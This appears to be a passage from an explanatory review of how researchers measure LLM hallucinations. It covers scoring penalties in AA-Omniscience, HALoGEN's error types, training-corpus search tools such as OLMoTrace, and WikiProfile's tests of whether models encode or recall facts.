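Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

This scoring sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models at the November 2025 launch.

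AA-Omniscience meets the second of Bang and colleagues' criteria but not the first. Its questions come from specialist sources that a developer may not have used for training, and Jackson and colleagues say they measure reliability against those sources rather than contradictions with training data. Timing is a smaller problem, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first published in 2025.

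Their hallucination rate also has an unusual denominator. The rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get fully right. The next table applies three current definitions to the same PreciseWikiQA results, which have no category for partially correct answers.

| Definition of the hallucination rate | Used in | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
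| Wrong answers / all questions | ERBench, Apertus 1.5 | 43.28% | 11.61% |
| Wrong answers / attempted questions | HalluLens | 45.15% | 26.84% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | AA-Omniscience | 91.29% | 16.98% |

The third definition measures how often a model answers when it should have declined, not how reliable its answers are. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Excluding partially correct answers, about 58% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were wrong, as were about 56% of GPT-5's.

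Claude 4.1 Opus led the index at launch with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led because of its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's 39%. It must therefore have answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it seldom declined to answer, and its hallucination rate by this definition was roughly 85%.

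By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting as the most accurate model, with 57%. Two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates, 17% and 22%, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. The share of a model's answers that are wrong also depends on its accuracy. With a hallucination rate of 17%, a model that gets 20% of all questions right is wrong in about 40% of its answers, while a model that gets 50% right is wrong in about 15%.

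Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, so newer scores may not be comparable with these. It also uses the results in its general Intelligence Index. In version 5.0 of that index, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate 5%. This looks like a scheme that favours guessing, but its effect depends on the model. If the definitions are unchanged, and *c* and *i* are now shares of all questions, the contribution is

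10*c* + 5(1 − *i*/(1 − *c*)).

For a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, a wrong answer lowers the score twice as much as a right answer raises it, because a right answer also raises the hallucination rate by shrinking its denominator. Such a model should answer only when it is at least 67% confident, a stricter threshold than that of the Omniscience Index. For a model that has answered nothing, the threshold is 33%.

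### Whether a refusal was false

All of these scores depend only on how many answers were right, wrong, partially right or refused. Two models could both have exactly the results of Llama-3.1-405B on PreciseWikiQA, even if the first had stored the answer to every question it declined and the second had stored none of them. The first model might decline because later training made it too cautious. Both would get the same score under any penalty, although all of the first model's refusals would be false and all of the second's justified.

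A penalty determines whether answering raises a model's expected score, which is separate from whether the model has the fact. Suppose a model has a weak memory of the year a town was founded, and its answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. The refusal is correct under the scoring rule but still false in the sense that the model had the fact. Conversely, a model that knows nothing about the subject of a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of guessing right. With a penalty of 0.5, it gains 0.25 points on average by making up an answer.

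Changing the instructions could reveal some false refusals. The code released for the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, runs every SimpleQA question on four models under different instructions about when to abstain. If a model declines under a strict instruction but gives the exact day, month and year of a painter's birth when told to guess, it had probably learned the date in training, because a lucky guess is unlikely. A correct answer would be much weaker evidence if only a few answers were plausible, and a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the model had learned the fact.

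## Searching training corpora for the answer

No scoring rule can show whether a model had learned the fact it got wrong. An evaluator with access to the training corpus can get more evidence by searching it for the correct fact and the model's wrong answer. If the corpus contains the correct fact, missing data didn't cause the error. If it contains the wrong answer, the model may have learned it there. If it contains neither, the model probably made the answer up. Most developers keep their training data secret, so the most reliable results come from the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI releases with their corpora.

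### How a search runs

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of the phrase "Space Needle was built" are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, and their positions in the list give the number of occurrences. Finding each one takes about 42 halvings in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. On the RedPajama corpus, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index and text together need seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens.

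Storage limits how much text researchers can index. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) replaces the standard suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed structure that takes up 7% as much space and still finds exact matches.

To check a senator's education, finding every document that mentions both the senator and the college, however far apart, can be more useful than searching for an exact phrase. What's In My Big Data, a toolkit that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2023, supports this with an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word. Researchers still use its public index of Dolma 1.7, for example in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026).

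With these tools, the user has to choose what to search for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that starts from a model's whole response:

1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the response that occur word for word in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. From a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 runs.
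3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response.

For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the search covers all 3.2 billion training documents, including those from the later stages that turn the model into a chatbot. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

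In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. If OLMo had written "1964 World's Fair" instead, OLMoTrace might have found "The Space Needle was built for the" in one document and "was built for the 1964 World's Fair" in another, about a building in New York. Because these runs overlap, the fourth step could merge them and highlight the whole false sentence, although no document contains it. Users would have to open the documents to discover this. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as supporting evidence or as causes of the output.

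### HALoGEN's tasks and scores

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 14 models hallucinate, then searched corpora for the sources of some of the errors. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. The model should attempt six of these: writing code, summarizing a text, simplifying a text, writing a biography, answering a yes-or-no question with a justification, and counting the items that meet a condition. It should decline the other three, which are requests for references supporting a false claim, for an account of a meeting between people whose lives didn't overlap, and for more items than a list contains.

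Programs and judge models break each response into units, such as package names, publication titles or single claims, and check each unit against a source chosen for the task. For code, the source is the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue of add-on Python software. A unit counts as a hallucination if it disagrees with established knowledge or with the supplied text, whether or not it matches the training data.

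Ravichander and colleagues report three scores:

- The response ratio, *R*, is the share of prompts that the model doesn't decline.
- The hallucination score, *H*, is the share of unsupported units in a response, averaged over the responses that aren't refusals.
- The utility score is *R*(1 − *H*) for tasks where the model should answer and 1 − *R* for tasks where it should decline.

On biographies, GPT-4 had a response ratio of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 0.13, which gives a utility of about 0.83 (the published figure, from unrounded data, is 0.82). When asked for references supporting false claims, it responded to 48% of prompts, for a utility of 0.52. About two-thirds of the titles it named were real, but this did not raise its utility because it should have declined to answer.

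The table shows results for five of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. The first four columns of figures are hallucination scores, and the last is the response ratio for impossible meetings.

| Model | Packages | Biographies | Yes-or-no questions | References | Described an impossible meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 13% | 86% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 17% | 83% | 62% | 4% |
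| Llama-3-70B | 6% | 35% | 87% | 56% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 52% | 79% | 78% | 68% |
| OLMo-7B | 6% | 62% | 87% | 75% | 66% |

The 14 models produced about 150,000 responses. Their rankings varied considerably by task, so a model's score on one task is a poor predictor of its errors on another.

### Three types of error

Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by what the training data contained. In a type A error, the data contained the correct fact. In a type B error, the data contained the incorrect fact or something that became false when taken out of context. In a type C error, the data contained neither. An error can be both type A and type B. For example, a corpus may include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii along with conspiracy websites that place his birth in Kenya.

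The searches used What's In My Big Data, with different rules for each task. For packages, the only check was whether the invented name occurred in a corpus. The table gives the rules for the other two factual tasks.

| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' education | A Wikipedia article giving the correct college is in the corpus | The senator and the wrong college appear together, and a sample of ten documents supports the false claim | The senator appears with neither college |
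| Impossible meetings | Both people's dates of birth and death appear in documents that name them | Both names appear in one document | The dates for at least one person are missing |

The type B rule for senators requires a document to support the false claim, while the rule for meetings requires only that two names appear together. The shares of each type are therefore not comparable between tasks.

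### Invented packages

The table shows how many of the distinct package names that HALoGEN counted as invented occur in each corpus. Ravichander and colleagues had the model's own pretraining data only for OLMo. For the Llama models they used C4 as a possible source, and for the GPT models they used OpenWebText, another public web corpus.

| Model | Corpus searched | Names found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
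| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 | 45% |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 | 52% |

Ravichander and colleagues count the matches as type B errors. With only 29 names, the figure for Llama-3-70B has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. A larger problem is what the matches mean. For each model, Ravichander and colleagues read documents that matched five of the names, and they found several explanations:

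- The name refers to a file in the programmer's own project.
- The package exists, but the index lists it under another name.
- The package is out of date.
- The name belongs to a class or function inside another package.
- The name comes from a program in another language.

The second explanation means that some of the "invented" packages are real. GPT-4's list includes `win32com`, which programmers install as part of the pywin32 package. A model that imports it has recalled something true, and the check against the index wrongly counts it as invented. Other names, such as `your_project_directory` and `yourapp`, look like placeholders for the user to replace, so they may not be claims that such a package exists. Llama-2-13B's list includes `container`, an ordinary word that any web corpus will contain.

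The names that the search didn't find are the clearest evidence of invention. Of OLMo's 73 names, 45 don't appear in Dolma, the corpus OLMo was pretrained on. A few of the 45 might still come from later training, because HALoGEN's searches covered only pretraining data. According to *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, the chat version of OLMo-7B also learned from two smaller collections of example responses and ratings.

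### Whether a false claim from the corpus is a hallucination

Under Bang and colleagues' definition, a model that says Obama was born in Kenya would not be hallucinating if it had learned the claim from a website. HALoGEN counts the answer as a hallucination because it is false, and labels it type B because the error may have come from the training data. The label is useful under either definition because it marks errors that only HALoGEN counts as hallucinations.

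However, type B also covers text taken out of context, and most of the explanations for the package names are of this kind. Suppose a programmer's code on the web contains the line `import my_adapter`, which loads a file from the same folder. The code doesn't support the claim that users can install a package called `my_adapter`. A model that tells them to install it is still hallucinating under Bang and colleagues' definition, even though the name came from the corpus.

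Type B therefore combines learned falsehoods, learned names that the model misuses and, because of the faulty check, some correct answers. Someone has to read the matching documents to tell these apart. Ravichander and colleagues did this for a few names per model and reported no count for each explanation, so their 72% is not an estimate of the share of Llama-3-70B's package errors that were learned.

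### Senators and impossible meetings

The senator questions ask, for example, whether any US senator from Kentucky attended the University of Pennsylvania. The right answer is always no, and a model that answers yes has to name someone. Mistral's Mixtral model named John Breckinridge. Ravichander and colleagues analysed 500 of these errors from Llama and OLMo models. For the Llama models, they commonly found the senator's real education in the C4 corpus.

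They describe type A errors as incorrect recollection and type C errors as fabrication, but their test for type A shows only that the correct fact was available. The model may never have stored that fact, or it may have stored it and failed to use it, because these questions require more than recalling one person's education. The model has to look for a senator who meets two conditions and conclude that nobody does. A model that could correctly say where Breckinridge studied might still name him because yes seemed to be the expected answer. So a type A error can be a made-up answer even when the corpus supports the correct one.

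For the impossible meetings, Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 errors from each of OLMo-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The two names rarely appeared in the same document for any of the three models, so type B errors were rare. This is stronger evidence than the senator result because the rule for type B was so lenient. It counted any document containing both names, even a list of famous people. Documents describing a meeting must be rarer still, so the models almost certainly invented the meetings. The main uncertainty is in the judge model's labels for whether a response confirmed a meeting, which matched human labels in 83% of 100 checked cases.

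The same asymmetry appears in HALoGEN's analysis of summaries and simplified texts. Of 50 hallucinated statements from OLMo's summaries, 23 added outside information, and about 20 of those contained a checkable fact. Ravichander and colleagues read ten relevant training documents for each fact and found no support for any of the facts. In simplified texts, by contrast, 65.3% of the hallucinated terms they could check occurred in pretraining data. But a term's presence in the corpus doesn't show that any document made the model's claim.

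### Web search as a substitute for the corpus

For models with secret training data, a search engine can sometimes replace the corpus. Agrawal and colleagues chose 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2 for five publication titles per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it hallucinated if Bing returned no results and grounded otherwise.

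Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100 and the others on 99 each, which shows that the search reliably distinguishes real titles from invented ones. The method also assumes that real titles were in the training data. Agrawal and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that publishers want people to find their articles and that titles are usually too specific to match by accident. The assumption is weaker for titles published after a model's training ended. The method may also become less reliable over time, because an exact search will find an invented reference once people copy it onto a web page.

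HALoGEN checks references against a narrower source, Semantic Scholar, which is a database of academic publications. One of HALoGEN's examples of hallucination is a response in which Llama-2-70B cited web pages from the World Health Organization and other health agencies. A scholarly database may not list such pages even if they exist, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the model made them up.

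### What a search can miss

C4 is a substitute for Llama's undisclosed training corpus. If Llama's developers used C4 or similar pages, a match in C4 suggests that the model was trained on the text. A failed search is very weak evidence that the text was missing from training, because the real corpus probably also contained newer pages, books and code. The eight names from Llama-3-70B that C4 lacks may be invented, or they may come from software released after C4's 2019 web crawl.

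Even with open models, researchers have to search the right version of the training corpus. *Dolma* (2024) describes a corpus of three trillion tokens, while the version that Jung and Gonen searched has more than 2.3 trillion. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* lists Dolma 1.7 as the pretraining data for OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues list a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion-parameter version. If the smaller models were also trained on olmo-mix-1124, Jung and Gonen's 2026 study searched a corpus that differs from the models' training data.

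Exact search also misses facts that the corpus states in different words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often pieces of standard question sets occur in a training corpus. For TriviaQA, 32% of five-token sequences and 41% of key phrases never appear in the corpus. One missing phrase is "December 2, 1805, battle", although any large English corpus will have many documents about the battle of Austerlitz, fought that day. An evaluator who searched only for the phrase would wrongly conclude that the model had no chance to learn the fact.

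Small changes in wording are enough to cause this. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests whether OLMoTrace can find the source of a piece of code after someone renames its variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell about 30 to 45 percentage points behind HST on mean reciprocal rank, a score that is highest when the true source comes first in the results. Each new name breaks the text into short runs that many unrelated documents share.

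*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora for a phrase while allowing words of similar meaning, extra words and missing words, so a search for "built for the 1962 World's Fair" could also find "erected for the 1962 World's Fair". It would probably still miss a fact that a reader has to piece together from several sentences. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their searches look for facts as they appear in the model's output and don't cover facts that documents only imply.

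### Presence in the corpus and use by the model

Even if a search of the correct corpus finds a document that plainly states the model's answer, the model may have produced the answer some other way. Kandpal and colleagues' results for rare facts show that a model often can't recall what its corpus contains, so it may have guessed a likely answer that a few documents happen to confirm.

A longer match is better evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce a long run of rare words by chance. But many facts have a natural wording, so a model that learned elsewhere when the Space Needle was built might write the same sentence as a web page that had no influence on it.

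A fabricated answer can also owe something to the corpus. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) looks for the parts of a prompt that trigger a particular false output in OLMo-7B. For each pair of trigger and false output, the researchers searched about 400 million Dolma documents and calculated

documents containing both the trigger and the false output / documents containing the trigger.

If 10,000 documents contain the trigger and 3,000 of them also contain the false output, the share is 0.3. They compared this share with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error in the model, and concluded that such associations help trace hallucinations to the training data. A document counts towards the share if it contains both the trigger and the false output, even if it doesn't make the false claim.

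A model may invent a meeting but take some of its details from training data. Falcon-40B wrote that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, a Catholic missionary who died in 1930, met as writers for *The Tonight Show*. No document is likely to describe such a meeting, so the error would not be type B under HALoGEN's general definition. But Rivers did become famous through *The Tonight Show*, and the model probably took the setting from its training data.

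Finding out whether an answer depended on particular documents requires a causal test. Influence functions use a model's internal calculations to estimate how much each training example affected an output, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. The most direct test is to remove the documents and train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but retraining a large model for every error would take far too much computation.

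## Asking for the same fact in many ways

A corpus search can show that a fact was available in training, but not that the model stored it. Researchers can test for storage more directly by asking for the fact repeatedly, in different wordings and settings. Suppose a model names the wrong club when asked where Oasis played their first concert, but correctly names the Boardwalk when asked another way. It has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it the first time. This test requires neither the training data nor the model's parameters, so it works on closed models. Its main weakness is that every extra attempt gives the model another chance to guess right.

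### Four degrees of knowing

For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed to find out which facts a model already knew before they trained it on new ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without chatbot training, and questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They put four worked examples of the same kind before each question and repeated the question with ten different sets of examples, without changing its wording.

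With each set of examples, Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer, in which the model always continues with the most probable token. They also collected 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly at random, so less probable answers sometimes appear. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Example of a gold answer |
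|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% | Ernest Holmes, founder of Science of Mind |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% | Punta Gorda, capital of Toledo District |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% | Journalist, the occupation of Scott McGrew |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Hubbard County, the location of Benedict |

They assume that a model must have "some association" with a fact if it ever gives the right answer. Their example of a weakly known fact makes this doubtful. When asked about Scott McGrew's work, the model gave answers that included film director, actor, musician and journalist. It may have been listing common occupations until one was right, since the worked examples would have indicated that the answer should be an occupation. Even if each sampled answer had only a 1% chance of being right by luck,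 there would be an 80% chance that at least one of 160 independent answers was right.

Later tests of the same model support the highly known and unknown categories better than the weakly known one. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on other facts and then asked the test questions again. The copies never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown questions correctly. When training stopped early, before the copies had memorized the new examples, they answered at least 95% of the highly known questions correctly. The same copies answered only 6.5% to 14.1% of the weakly known questions correctly, which puts weakly known facts much closer to unknown facts than to highly known ones.

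Asking repeatedly helped the researchers identify unknown facts. When they used fewer than ten sets of examples, the copies later answered more questions about supposedly unknown facts correctly. Some of these facts had looked unknown only because the model hadn't recalled them in response to the first few prompts.

### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test storage and recall with separate questions. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages.

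The researchers started with 10,000 pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates, places and other items that could serve as answers. It kept an item only if the preceding text allowed just one correct completion, and that completion was hard to guess and unlikely to change. It then wrote the questions and used Google Search to discard any with more than one possible answer. Facts with even one rejected question were dropped, which left about 2,200. The researchers then inspected 237 facts on which each of four leading models had failed at least one question, and removed 43 with faulty questions.

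One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The table shows how the ten questions test it.

| Questions | What the model sees | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| One completion | The Wikipedia text up to "along with bassist" | Encoding |
| One contextual question | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist's name | Encoding |
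| Two direct questions | Only a question about who the bassist was, in two wordings | Recall |
| Two reverse questions | Only a question about which band Paterson formed, in two wordings | Recall |
| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options | Recognition |

Each model answered every question eight times. A judge model marked the answers, and the grade for a question *q* is

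*g*(*q*) = *c*/(*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if it gets a grade above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if it gets a grade above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The encoding questions imitate the conditions under which the model met the fact in training, while the others test whether it can recall the fact without that help.

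The grade ignores refusals and partly correct answers, so a model that declined six times and answered correctly twice would get a perfect grade of 1. This had little effect in the study, because refusals and partly correct answers made up less than 5% of the models' responses. The rule would be much less suitable for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 83% of the questions in PreciseWikiQA.

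The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. It agreed with a GPT-5-based judge on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses, so the choice of judge probably made little difference. The questions may still suit Gemini models, because a Gemini model wrote and filtered them.

### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues tested each model with and without thinking, by which they mean writing out intermediate steps before answering. Some models are trained to do this, and the researchers prompted the others to reason step by step. They always tested encoding without thinking, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it hasn't stored. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

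| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but doesn't encode it, made up less than 0.5% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to chance or marking errors and leave them out.

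They collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models. The next table gives the share of facts with each profile for six of those models. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the leading models of 2025, but their developers have since released newer ones.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
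| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about a third. Calderon and colleagues give this range as 25–33% in their introduction and 26–34% in their results. The profile shares in the second and fourth columns support the second range, adding up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. It encoded 92.1% of the facts, including 35.5% of the total that it failed to recall directly.

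These results support the coverage assumption for leading models and prominent Wikipedia facts. If a model can complete a fact in its original context, the fact was very probably in its training data. However, WikiProfile's facts come from opening paragraphs, while PreciseWikiQA's come from a random section of the page. Details from later sections appear less often on other websites, so models probably encode fewer of them.

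Larger models encode more facts, and in Google's Gemma 3 family they also directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode. Encoding failures fell from 85% for the model with one billion parameters to 23% for the one with 27 billion, while the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from about 6% to about 47%. Recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32%, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall. But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it encodes, so a larger model has more facts it could fail to recall.

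### Rare facts and reverse questions

Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. found that models from 2022 and earlier often failed on rare facts. WikiProfile suggests that newer models do encode many of these facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a drop of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second, a drop of 21 points. If this also holds for PreciseWikiQA, many of a current model's wrong answers about obscure pages are recall failures, and more of its refusals are false than you would expect from the rarity of the facts.

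The direction of the question also affects whether a model recalls a fact. GPT-5 correctly answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and a common explanation is that models learn a link between two names only in the order in which the text gives them. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model chose from four options. They conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

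The multiple-choice results don't rule out the older explanation. A model that has stored only the link from Love and Money to its bassist, Bobby Paterson, could still answer the reverse question correctly by checking each of the four bands and choosing the one whose bassist was Paterson.

### At least one against all

The definitions make recall failures more likely for a reason unrelated to memory. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two encoding questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly each time it is asked any of these six questions. To pass a question, it needs a grade above 0.5, which means at least five correct answers out of eight, and it has a 59% chance of getting them. It will pass at least one of the two encoding questions 84% of the time, but all four recall questions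 only 12% of the time. Most such facts would count as encoded but not known, although the model does equally well on every question. At an 80% chance per answer, the two figures are 99.7% and 79%.

This can explain only some of the results. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to a question to be correct, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. A model with a 60% chance of getting each answer right would rarely get all eight right, so the leading models answer most of the encoding questions consistently.

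The reverse questions account for more of the recall failures. GPT-5 passed all four recall questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded and the two direct questions for 82.9%, so leaving out the reverse questions cuts the share of encoded facts it fails to recall from about 35% to 17%. The lower figure is more relevant to an error on a benchmark such as PreciseWikiQA. If a model names the wrong bassist for Love and Money, whether it could name the band when given the bassist doesn't explain the error.

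Calderon and colleagues defend the difference between the two rules by arguing that one successful completion is enough to show that a fact is in the parameters, while knowledge should hold up under any wording or direction. Their standard for knowledge is reasonable if the goal is dependability, but a single completion is convincing evidence of a stored fact only if the model can't work out the answer from the prompt.

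That text is usually about 100 words long and may contain useful clues. The text for the band Love and Money gives its genre, city and founding year and names the other founders. Few readers could guess "Bobby Paterson" from this, but similar details could narrow down a place, a date or a nationality. Gemini's filter was meant to remove answers that could be guessed this way, but a strong model may be able to guess some that the filter classified as hard.

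The smallest Gemma model provides a rough check. It was given the same text but encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the answers to most questions can't be obvious from the context. A larger model is better at inference, so it could guess more of them. A fairer control would use pages about events after a model's training cutoff, where any correct completion must be a guess. If the model completed 10% of those facts correctly, some of the 95–98% encoded by leading models would probably be guesses too.

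### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but didn't directly know, though this range covers only models specially trained for thinking, such as the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models. For the others, the rates calculated from the profile shares were lower, from about 34% for GPT-4.1 to 4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least viewed pages and 11.3 for the most viewed. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

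Since naming a band's bassist doesn't require several steps, it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so at least one of the eight is more likely to be right.
- It lets the model infer the answer from other facts.
- It helps the model recall a fact it has stored.

To test the first, they estimated a model's chances of giving different numbers of correct answers if asked the question eight more times. A model that was right in two of eight tries has an estimated success rate of 25%, which gives it a 90% chance of being right at least once in another eight tries, but only an 11% chance of being right at least four times. If thinking only added variety, models would get more questions right at least once but wouldn't become more consistent. The models with special training did become more consistent.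 The Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, which reasoned only when prompted to, found more correct answers but gave them less consistently. For these models, step-by-step prompting seems mainly to have produced more guesses.

Inference is harder to rule out. In the models with special training, thinking recovered a far smaller share of the facts they hadn't encoded than of those they had. Calderon and colleagues give the share for unencoded facts as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The profile shares give about 4–19%, which fits the wider range better. For the best models, the percentages come from very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking produced the answer to about six. We would expect a lower share for unencoded facts if thinking helps recall, but also if it helps inference, because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure band probably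 has fewer related facts to infer from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but favour recall because the questions don't require deduction.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) tests two ways that thinking could help with such simple questions. The first is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever they contain. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with a short meaningless sequence. The second is factual priming, in which the model first writes down related facts that help it retrieve the answer. For the Oasis question, these might be details of the Manchester music scene. According to Calderon and colleagues, the study found evidence for both mechanisms. It also examines what happens to the final answer when the facts in the thinking are hallucinated.

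A benchmark that tests a model only without thinking will therefore count as errors many facts that the model could recover by thinking. If the model always thinks before answering, a correct answer could come from either memory or inference, so the benchmark has to test encoding separately, as WikiProfile does.

### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Kim and colleagues use repeated questions to divide errors into types. Of the 91 papers they audited, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge to correct their errors. Most of these papers (11% of all 91) did not test whether another wording or setting would fix the error. In a survey, 19 of 24 authors ranked whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it among the most important distinctions between hallucinations.

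In the audit, 40% of papers define hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as inconsistent output. It has no category for definitions based on training data, and it groups HalluLens with the papers that count any factual error.

The proposed test starts with a question and its original answer. If that answer isn't correct, the evaluator asks again with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, which control how much randomness there is in the choice of tokens. The question then gets one of three labels:

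- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variation produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the correct answer, but at least one response admits uncertainty.
- **Confabulation:** every response is wrong, and none admits uncertainty.

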